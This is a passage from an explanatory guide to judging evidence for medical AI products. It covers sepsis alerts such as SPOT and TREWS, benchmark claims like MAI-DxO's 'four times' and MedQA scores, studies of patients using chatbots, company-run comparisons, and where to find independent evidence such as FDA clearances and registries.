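HCA won a national patient safety award for SPOT. The award citation, in The Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum's *Making Health Care Better* (2020), says sepsis mortality improved by about 23% compared with 2017, but doesn't explain the calculation. SPOT may have changed which patients were counted as having sepsis. Perlin said in 2018 that it was identifying "at least one-third more cases". If 150 of 1,000 recorded patients died before SPOT, and SPOT added 333 patients with mild cases who all survived, the death rate would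 fall from 15% to 11.3%, a drop of 25%, without any lives being saved. If the added patients died at half the rate of the others, the drop would be 12.5%.

New cases could therefore explain all, part or none of the 23%. Perlin described the extra patients as people staff would otherwise have noticed too late. Staff might still have recorded many of them as having sepsis eventually, in which case patients like them would have been in the old figures too.

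A count of deaths avoids part of this problem, because adding patients can't lower it. Jax Daily Record's *HCA Healthcare* reports 1,200 fewer sepsis deaths across the company in eight months with SPOT than in the same months a year earlier. The newspaper appears to have taken the figure from a 2020 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which is the next place to look. The drop in deaths is better evidence than the 23%, but it is still a before-and-after comparison, and HCA says its hospitals were already saving lives from sepsis before SPOT.

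Los Robles Health System, one of HCA's hospitals, makes a stronger claim. Its *Life-saving SPOT program functions as "smoke detector for sepsis" in Ventura County* (2025) reports that more than 3,000 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock were treated that year in HCA's Far West Division, "with a nearly 90% survival rate because of SPOT". This credits SPOT with every survivor, but the hospital gives no survival rate for similar patients treated without it. SPOT would have saved about 60 of the 3,000 patients if 88% would have survived anyway, and none if 90% would have.

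HCA has the size and experience to test SPOT properly. The 2019 release describes REDUCE MRSA, a trial that randomised 43 hospitals and included nearly 75,000 patients. In 18 months it showed that treating every intensive care patient to remove bacteria from the body cut bloodstream infections by 44%. When Perlin spoke to Becker's Hospital Review, 154 of HCA's 185 hospitals were using SPOT, so the company could have randomised the order in which hospitals got it. It could still publish each hospital's monthly deaths and the date SPOT began there. Until it does, the claim of 8,000 lives saved is unproven, and we don't know how many of them were saved because of SPOT.

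### TREWS and the 18%

The sepsis alert TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) came out of research at Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health, founded by Johns Hopkins professor Suchi Saria, sells it. Announcing the alert's 510(k) clearance in May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) wrote that when clinicians act on its alerts in time, "sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in the hospital". Cleveland Clinic (2025), a customer, made the stronger claim that the alert's accuracy and high uptake "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality".

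Unlike HCA's 8,000, the 18% figure has a published source, a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Bayesian Health describes the study as covering 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, 17,538 of them with sepsis. But the 18% comes from comparing 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and took longer or never confirmed it for the other 2,657. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the death rate was about 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours.

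All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones. The company's phrase "when clinicians act" mentions the response but not its speed, and Cleveland Clinic's sentence leaves out both. Healthcare Dive reported the actual comparison alongside the company's version. Scientific American and a later paper, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, both called the study a "trial". "Cohort study" would be more accurate, because nobody randomised the patients.

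Doctors may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients they already suspected of having sepsis and were about to treat. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested how much such a pattern could matter. They took records of more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems and invented an alert that went off at random:

1. For each patient, a computer flipped a virtual coin repeatedly from arrival, and the "alert" fired at the first head.
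2. The researchers kept patients with sepsis who received their first antibiotic in the 24 hours after the alert.
3. If a patient already had a result above 1 mmol/L for lactate, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, a second flip put the patient in the "study" group 60% of the time.
4. Everyone else went into the "control" group.

In one health system, 3.3% of the study group died in hospital, compared with 6.4% of the control group. In the other, the rates were 3.6% and 5.1%. The alert was imaginary, so it couldn't have helped anyone, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a patient had already had a lactate test.

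In *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied that real clinicians would ignore an alert that fired at random. They also published figures showing that the coin-flip model assumes a much stronger link between earlier tests and prompt confirmation than they found in their data.

| Ordered in the 24 hours before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
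|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

They then repeated their analysis, adjusting for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was. The gap in deaths shrank to 2.73 points, or 15% in relative terms, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 4.52 points.

The reply answers the specific objection well. Nemati and colleagues showed that this kind of bias could produce a gap, but they did not show that it produced this one, and most of the gap remained after the adjustment they had asked for. However, the table shows that doctors were already further along in caring for the patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure a clinician's suspicion directly, so some of the remaining gap could come from that suspicion.

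Even with perfect adjustment, the study could show only that a fast response to an alert is better than a slow one. A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs to know whether its patients would do better with it than without it. That comparison would include patients the alert misses and any delays that false alarms cause. According to Nemati and colleagues, the original paper concluded that large randomised trials were needed to confirm its findings.

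Both sides have commercial interests (Saria runs Bayesian Health, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the start-up Healcisio), but both papers include their numbers. A fair version of the claim would be: "Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before treatment, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die, though part of that difference may be because the two groups of patients were different to begin with."

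### What randomised trials of sepsis alerts have found

An earlier report in AHRQ's series found moderately strong evidence that automated sepsis alerts improve care and outcomes. The newer review focused on randomised trials and the better observational studies, and found no demonstrated effect on deaths, length of stay or the speed of treatment in adults. It included two randomised trials beyond those covered by earlier reviews.

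In one trial, the warning also notified a pharmacist, and emergency patients got antibiotics 42 minutes sooner. In the alert group, 6% of patients died, compared with 9.9% in the control group. Chance could explain that difference, because each group had only about 300 patients and, by the sample-size formula, a gap that wide requires about 750 per group. In the other trial, the alert group's odds of death were 0.9 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.46, which is compatible with either a large benefit or substantial harm. Both hospitals stopped their trials early to give every patient the alert, so they lost the chance to find out whether it saved lives.

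*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts for emergency departments, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened after staff began using the alert. One of the three, a cluster randomised trial in Thailand, provides good evidence for a process claim. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it.

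The most encouraging result on deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial of alerts based on qSOFA, a simple score that uses a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Critical Care Reviews describes a stepped-wedge design in which wards ran the alerts silently until their turn came. Arabi and colleagues carried out the trial in Saudi Arabia and reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, after adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. This makes it more plausible that an AI alert could save lives, but a company should now also show that its product does better than a score based on three bedside measurements.

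Faster treatment doesn't always save lives. *Refining trial design in sepsis management* (Helms, Póvoa and Jaber, 2024) discusses a large stepped-wedge trial in which emergency departments gave patients with suspected sepsis a set of treatments within an hour. This didn't reduce deaths in hospital within 28 days. But doctors already suspected sepsis in these patients, and an alert might help more with patients whom nobody suspects of having it.

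*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported fewer deaths on hospital units randomised to use an early warning system. The system warns of deterioration in general, so the result can't support a claim that a sepsis product reduces deaths.

### Reporting standards and risk of bias

Researchers have agreed on several standards for studies of medical AI, which serve different purposes. Companies sometimes cite these standards as a sign of quality.

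| Standard | Where it applies | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for randomised trials of AI | Which version will staff use, and what will they do with its output? |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of those trials | How did the researchers handle poor-quality input data, and what errors did the AI make? |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How did clinicians use the tool, and did it cause any safety problems? |
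| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that build or test a prediction model | Who were the patients, how was the condition defined, and did predicted risks match real ones? |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviews of prediction model studies | Could the choice of patients, predictors, outcome or analysis have distorted the result? |
| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | How certain is the estimated effect? |

SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI are guides to complete reporting. A study can follow them fully and still have a design that can't support its conclusion. If the fictional company published its patient counts, dates, software version and definition of sepsis, readers would know what it had done, but its comparison would still have no control group.

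Rossetti's trial comes with a checklist that gives the page covering each CONSORT item, including the items for AI and for cluster trials. Readers can use it to quickly find, for instance, how the researchers randomised the units, but they still have to decide whether the method was sound. A trial report that said "We gave the alert to patients admitted on even dates" would fully describe its method, but the method would be poor because staff could predict who would get the alert.

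Poor reporting can also make a good study look weak. AHRQ's reviewers rated the risk of bias as "unclear" in both of the randomised trials they reviewed, in one case because they couldn't tell how the researchers had randomised patients. They used a Cochrane tool for the trials and ROBINS-I for studies without randomisation. PROBAST+AI is a similar tool for prediction models. A low risk of bias on PROBAST+AI makes a claim about accuracy more believable, but not a claim that patients live longer.

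Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if they tested different patients or products from the ones in question, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing. They can raise it for observational studies, for example when the effect is very large.

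The fictional company's comparison would start at low and drop to very low because of its bias. AHRQ used a similar scale and gave a low rating to the evidence on how alerts in emergency departments and across hospitals affect deaths. The rating describes confidence in the findings, so some alerts may work and others may do nothing.

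## When the claim rests on a test score

Many claims about medical AI rest on a score from a test that involves no patients. OpenEvidence makes an AI that answers doctors' clinical questions. On 8 September 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's model Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The same day, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) described a study of OpenEvidence's errors about medications, including a dangerously high dose.

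Both reports can be right, because the pharmacy researchers almost certainly tested an earlier model and an exam covers only some of what doctors ask. A checker should find out whether the model with the perfect score is the one doctors use.

In the six-level model of efficacy, a test score belongs at level two, diagnostic accuracy. A high score can fail to improve patients' health for several reasons. The writer of an exam question has picked out the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may not mention chest pain until the end of the visit. The doctors who scored lower than the AI may have worked under conditions that no doctor faces in practice. People using the AI may leave out a symptom or ignore good advice. And if the advice matches what the doctor already planned to do, the patient's care doesn't change.

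### Microsoft's "four times"

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced results for the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test behind that sentence. They turned 304 of the journal's published cases into a kind of game:

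1. The player, a doctor or an AI, reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. The player asks questions or orders tests, and a "gatekeeper" AI that holds the full case file answers. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one.
3. The player names a diagnosis when ready.
4. A "judge" AI compares it with the published diagnosis, and another program adds up what the tests and visits would have cost.

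This test is harder than a multiple-choice exam. King and Nori say multiple-choice exams make AI look more capable than it is. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who proposes diagnoses and one who challenges them. It performed best when run on OpenAI's o3 model.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
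| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setup | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setup | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The "more than four times" claim is arithmetically correct, since 85.5 ÷ 19.9 is 4.3. But o3 alone scored almost four times the same baseline, so most of the gap comes from the underlying model rather than Microsoft's system.

The announcement also said that MAI-DxO reaches the correct diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The setup that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians, while the setup that scored 79.9% cost 19% less than the physicians. A reader could easily assume that one setup achieved both the 85.5% score and the lower cost. Microsoft could still defend the wording by citing the cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the most accurate setup and $14,900 for the physicians.

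The physicians were a weak comparison group. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, while the journal's cases often need several specialists. The researchers also told them not to use search engines, AI or any other online source. This was reasonable, because a search could have turned up the published answer, and King and Nori say the restriction made for a fair comparison with "raw human performance". But generalists can look things up when they treat patients.

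Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, made this criticism and added that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions. The small number matters less, because the 21 made 764 diagnoses and the best physician got 41% right. Recruiting more generalists under the same rules would be unlikely to close the gap, but specialists with access to colleagues and textbooks might narrow it a great deal.

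Some other possible problems with the comparison turn out to be minor. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's 85.5% covers all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the AI probably hadn't memorised the answers. The judge ran on o3, the same model as the best-scoring system, but when Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

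A more serious gap is that no patient in the test was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and five have a rare disease. If the AI ordered tests for a rare disease in 10% of the other 995, about 100 people would be tested needlessly. The study can't show whether the true rate is 1% or 30%.

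Microsoft's announcement disclosed the main limits, saying that the physicians worked without their usual resources, that everyday cases need further testing, and that the system is "not yet approved for clinical use". These caveats come well after the opening claim, and headlines don't include them. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, used a headline that compared the tool simply with "doctors". The article also said the tool is trained using the US medical licensing exam, but the paper says MAI-DxO relies on prompting and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

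A fair version of the claim would be: "On 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO's most accurate setup found the diagnosis 85.5% of the time. Twenty-one generalists who couldn't look anything up found it 19.9% of the time on the 56 newest cases." That is an impressive result about accuracy, but Nori and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the system works in clinical use.

### When people have to use the chatbot

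Microsoft's gatekeeper answered every question in clinical language, unlike real patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.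 Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The models suggested a relevant condition less often when a participant described the case, and participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms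 of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The paper's abstract says the chatbot groups did "no better than the control group". That is true for choosing an action, but it understates the result for identifying conditions, where the control group did significantly better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release about the study, repeats the softer wording and also says that each participant received all ten scenarios.

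Exam scores didn't predict these results. A model could score above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions, of which the researchers used 236, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Replacing the participants with an AI that played the patient didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

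The study is limited because all three models it tested have been superseded and none of its participants were ill. They made decisions about imaginary cases, so the study did not measure health. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and draw out the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on benchmarks, but they say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. A company that says its new model has solved the problem should therefore have tested it with people.

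Trained users can also gain little from a good model. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors using AI diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

### Newer tests and real records

In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on written cases of varying urgency, without human users. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the product advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed care immediately. Its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which few people have at home. These results are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that people would be safer without the product. Participants in all four of Bean's groups, including the control group,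 also tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were.

Other researchers have tested models on real records instead of invented cases. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises BRIDGE, which tested 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation.

NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE, scores AI advice for potential harm to patients. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the researchers had run 1,100 real clinical cases through each model and collected about 13,000 judgements from physicians. Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect such errors, because it lists the right answer among the options.

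Companies quickly turned the rankings into advertising. Doximity, a digital platform for US medical professionals, announced that its AI had outranked OpenEvidence and leading general models. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) put AMBOSS's AI first, ahead of Doximity. Fortune wrote that Doximity ranked first. Doximity's headline doesn't mention AMBOSS, so the two companies' headlines can both be true, but Fortune's ranking conflicts with AMBOSS's. Readers can settle the conflict by checking the date and the list of products in the benchmark's own results.

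OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Fortune that a rigorous study wouldn't let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a "re-test", and pointed out that NOHARM had not been peer reviewed. His first objection deserves an answer, because a second score is weaker evidence if the company could see the questions before trying again. That same month, OpenEvidence (2026) issued a release titled "Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined", citing an independent Stanford-Harvard study, but doctors' preference for a tool doesn't show how safe its answers are.

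Real records make a test more realistic, but the patients in them have already had their care. Nobody's treatment depends on the AI's answer.

### The comparator that nobody built

Studies of prediction models can also make a product look better by leaving out a strong comparator. In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) audited 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan, blood tests and a patient's history. Such studies usually report how much higher the combined model's AUROC is than a single-source model's.

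Suppose the combined model has an AUROC of 0.86, a model using only the scan gets 0.81, and one using only blood tests gets 0.75. The gain over the best single source is 0.05. If the researchers never built the scan-only model, they would report a gain of 0.11 over blood tests alone, and a hospital might pay for blood tests that add little to the scan.

Feng found 78 studies that had built a model for every source and reported the figures needed to repeat this exercise. Leaving out the strongest single-source model would have raised their average gain from 0.046 to 0.108. These full comparisons are becoming less common, appearing in 69.1% of the studies from an earlier review but an estimated 46.0% of those published since.

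None of the 177 studies evaluated its model prospectively, by making predictions for patients as they came in and then seeing what happened. Yet 84.0% of the older studies and an estimated 87.7% of the newer ones claimed that the model could be useful in the clinic or would improve care. These claims were about as common in studies with no evidence about decisions as in the rest.

Most of the claims were mild. Feng counted sentences such as "this model may support clinical decisions", which are hard to call false. Only 3.7% of the older studies and an estimated 13.7% of the newer ones said outright that the model would improve care or outcomes. The audit covers only what each paper reported. A developer may have published a later prospective test separately, so it's worth searching for the model by name before concluding that nobody has tested it.

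### Who chose the questions and the graders

On 29 October 2026 Doximity published research on drug doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the company's new dose verification tool had outperformed general-use AI models, which Doximity says are rife with errors.

The result is plausible. A tool built for one task should do well at it, and the University of Wisconsin study shows that even an AI made for clinicians can get a dose dangerously wrong. But Doximity sells the winner. Before repeating the claim, a checker should ask:

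- Who wrote the questions, and did Doximity use similar ones while building the tool?
- Who decided which dose was correct, and did the graders know which AI had given each answer?
- Which versions of the rival models did Doximity test, and could they look up a drug's label?
- How many of the dangerous errors would a doctor or pharmacist have caught?

Doximity's earlier comparisons show why vote shares can be hard to interpret. In one, Doximity (2026) reported that residents, doctors still in training, picked its tool as the best in 69% of 4,688 side-by-side ratings, against 24% for OpenEvidence and 6% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share could be low partly because few residents compared it with Doximity's tool. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) covers another 1,315 ratings, in which physicians put their own questions to each product. In 67% of them, the physician called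 the preferred answer "nearly the same" or only a "bit better", so a large share of votes can come from small differences.

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published an outside comparison of specialised medical AI tools with general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes from a widely used medical reference, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three of the study's measures, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Axios (2026) noted that the assumed advantage of specialised models had given OpenEvidence and its peers a potential defence against companies such as OpenAI.

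OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company also accused them of bias and irredeemable errors in method. UpToDate said the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests.

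The best objection is that the general models may have seen the public benchmarks' questions and answers during training. The journal's reviewers raised a similar worry. But the objection applies just as much to OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA, which the company announced less than three months after the study came out.

In response to the reviewers, Oermann's team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that these questions were the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi also said that asking doctors for an overall ranking favours general models, because they write more fluently. UpToDate's complaint is partly justified, because the researchers published their scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set of questions.

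A later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), had the opposite result. OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who did the grading, although the study's researchers don't work for the company.

| Comparison | Questions | Graders | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann's team, public benchmarks | 500 from MedQA and HealthBench | Three AI models | General models |
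| Oermann's team, real questions | 100 based on physicians' queries | 12 physicians, blinded, three per answer | General models |
| *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* | Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, blinded | OpenEvidence |
| Doximity's survey of residents | The residents' own | The same residents | Doximity |

The two blinded comparisons of answers to physicians' questions may both be right. People who use OpenEvidence probably ask it the kinds of question it handles well. Graders in the OpenEvidence study also rated source quality and how easily a reader could verify an answer, while Oermann's rated clarity and completeness along with correctness and safety. The OpenEvidence study used newer versions of two of the three general models. It also released its questions, answers and ratings so that anyone can reanalyse them,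 which partly makes up for the company's role.

Rodman's own habits fit this reading, since he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. He also doubts that anyone expects reference material to affect patients' outcomes by itself. His point is a fair defence of a company that says only that its answers are accurate. If the company says its product improves health, the relevant view is Ghassemi's, that there is "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems does.

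### What a test score can support

A bad score is often more informative to a buyer than a good one. If an AI gets a dose wrong when the question states the patient's weight, age and kidney function, it is unlikely to do better when a hurried doctor leaves one of them out. A hospital can therefore reasonably reject a product for a bad score without waiting for a trial.

Scores are also useful for comparing products or versions if all are tested on the same unseen questions and the graders don't know which one gave each answer. A developer who learns that most harmful errors are omissions knows what to fix. Repeating the test after an update can show whether the fix worked or broke something else.

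Sometimes a company claims only that its AI is accurate. If it advertises that the AI finds the right dose in 99% of look-ups, a large test with realistic questions and independent graders is the right evidence, and asking for a count of lives saved would be unreasonable.

A high score can also justify the cost of a better study. MAI-DxO's results are a strong reason to find out what happens when doctors use such a system with ordinary patients, including the many who have nothing seriously wrong. That requires a study with a control group, such as the one Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, ran on an AI assistant.

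## Finding independent data and knowing what it leaves out

A company chooses which studies to cite, so a checker also needs to look for evidence the company didn't choose. Much of it is free to search, but every source leaves something out, and so do the surveys researchers build from these sources.

### Where to look

A search needs the product's current name, any earlier names, the company and, if possible, the version.

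1. **The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices** gives each device's name, company, decision date and submission number. Numbers beginning with K are 510(k) clearances. DEN marks a De Novo decision, for a new kind of device with no earlier equivalent, and P marks premarket approval, for high-risk devices. Software that is exempt from FDA review won't be on the list.
2. **The clearance summary**, which the FDA's database usually provides, names the earlier device that the company compared its product with and describes the company's tests. Other regulators reveal less. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covered 36 AI products for eye images, found details of the main trials behind an approval only on the FDA's website.
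3. **ClinicalTrials.gov**, a US registry, holds researchers' trial plans, the sponsors' names and a history of changes. Some records describe a product without naming it, so it helps to search for the disease as well.
4. **PubMed** is a free index of medical papers. Entering a trial's registration number, followed by the tag "si" in square brackets, finds papers that list the number. Many papers leave it out, so a checker should search for the product's names too.
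5. **The Health AI Register** lists AI products for medical imaging that have a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. EU law requires makers to have clinical evidence but doesn't make them publish it, so the register can show that a product exists without showing how well it works.
6. **Assessment bodies** judge whether a product is worth using or paying for. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS in England and publishes its reasoning and timetables. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US non-profit, reviews whole categories of digital health products. Neither covers more than a small share of what is on sale.
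7. **A hospital's own test** can show how the product performs on local patients. Few hospitals publish these tests, so a checker may have to ask.

For a local test, a hospital can run the product silently, so that staff don't see its output, and compare the output with confirmed diagnoses. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

Here *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 8 percentage points, the hospital needs 96 patients with sepsis. If 5% of its patients have sepsis, it will need about 1,900 admissions to find that many. A silent test can't show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the alarms.

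### What a 510(k) clearance shows

"Substantially equivalent" means a device has the same intended use as the earlier one and is as safe and effective. For AI that reads scans, the company often shows this by testing the product on stored scans with known diagnoses. A clearance is therefore reasonable evidence that the product performed its stated task in the company's tests, but it isn't evidence that patients did better.

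The comparisons can also form a chain. If the FDA cleared product C because it resembled B, and B because it resembled A, it's possible that nobody has tested whether any of the three improves patients' health.

Clearance also doesn't show that two products give the same result. Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues reviewed AI that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026). They found three small studies that ran different programs on the same patients' scans. The measurements differed systematically, so a patient could qualify for treatment according to one program but not another.

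Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. A recall can mean anything from a software fix to withdrawal from sale, so the 6% isn't the share of products that were dangerous.

### How much evidence the surveys found

Four surveys give a rough picture of the evidence on AI devices. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of products sold in Europe. The table compares it with a count of US devices, a review of lung-screening products and a review of eye-image products.

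| Products | With evidence | What the studies measured | Independence from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US | 34 linked to a registered trial | Patient-centred outcomes for 3 devices | Companies alone sponsored 32 of the 34 trials |
| 173 radiology products sold in Europe | 66% had a peer-reviewed paper | 31% had a study at level three of efficacy or above | 45% of the newer papers |
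| 16 lung-screening products sold in Europe | 10 had a peer-reviewed paper | No patient outcomes | 45% of papers |
| 36 eye-image products | 29 had a peer-reviewed paper | 11 of 131 studies let the AI affect care, and one of those was randomised | 38% of studies |

In the radiology survey, only 36% of 100 products had a peer-reviewed paper in 2020. Among 85 products on the market in both 2020 and 2023, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. A product may therefore lack papers only because it is new.

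Antonissen and colleagues call level three of the efficacy model higher-level evidence. Level three covers changes in a doctor's diagnosis, so a study in which radiologists changed their minds after seeing the AI's output would count. It would therefore be wrong to describe the 31% as the share of products with evidence of better health.

The radiology survey stopped collecting papers in March 2023, so it leaves out later trials such as MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The lung-screening review by Antonissen and colleagues reused the survey's papers and added newer ones, so the two aren't independent evidence. The Health AI Register supplied the product lists, and both papers list it among their researchers' affiliations.

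The number of independent studies is 49 in the eye survey's abstract but 50 in its results section. According to the results, 81 of the 131 studies had funding from the manufacturer, an author linked to it, or both. That leaves 50, so the 38% is probably right. Two of the products in the survey have been used in national screening programmes in Scotland and Portugal for more than a decade, so there can be long experience with a product even when trials are scarce.

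### Checking "3 of 1,357"

The US count is the most quotable of these figures, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a company's claim. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence in three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed for each device's name and maker together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. Another program collected trial registration numbers from the devices' 510(k) summaries.
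3. The researchers used those numbers to look for published papers.

The second step misses trials that start after the FDA clears a device, because the company writes its summary before then. The researchers also couldn't read every summary in full, and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies.

HeartFlow's software, which the FDA first authorised in 2014, estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A later randomised trial, PRECISE, compared usual testing with a strategy that used CT scans and, where needed, HeartFlow's analysis. Its main measure combined deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and invasive examinations that found no blocked artery.

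PRECISE also shows why a combined measure needs careful reading. Qin and colleagues point out that the strategy did better because it avoided unnecessary invasive examinations, while deaths and heart attacks were slightly more common with it. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* later examined what happened when England's NHS adopted the software. A search that relied on clearance summaries could easily miss both studies, as well as MASAI, which began after the FDA had first cleared the product it tested.

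The count's supplement lists its trials, so a reader can look for these by registration number. A listed trial can still be left out of the 3, because the researchers classified each trial by its main measure. A trial that mainly measured accuracy but also recorded deaths would count as an accuracy trial.

The 3 is therefore best treated as a minimum, but the broad conclusion would hold even if the search had missed 30 devices with outcome trials. The total would then be 33, or 2.4% of 1,357.

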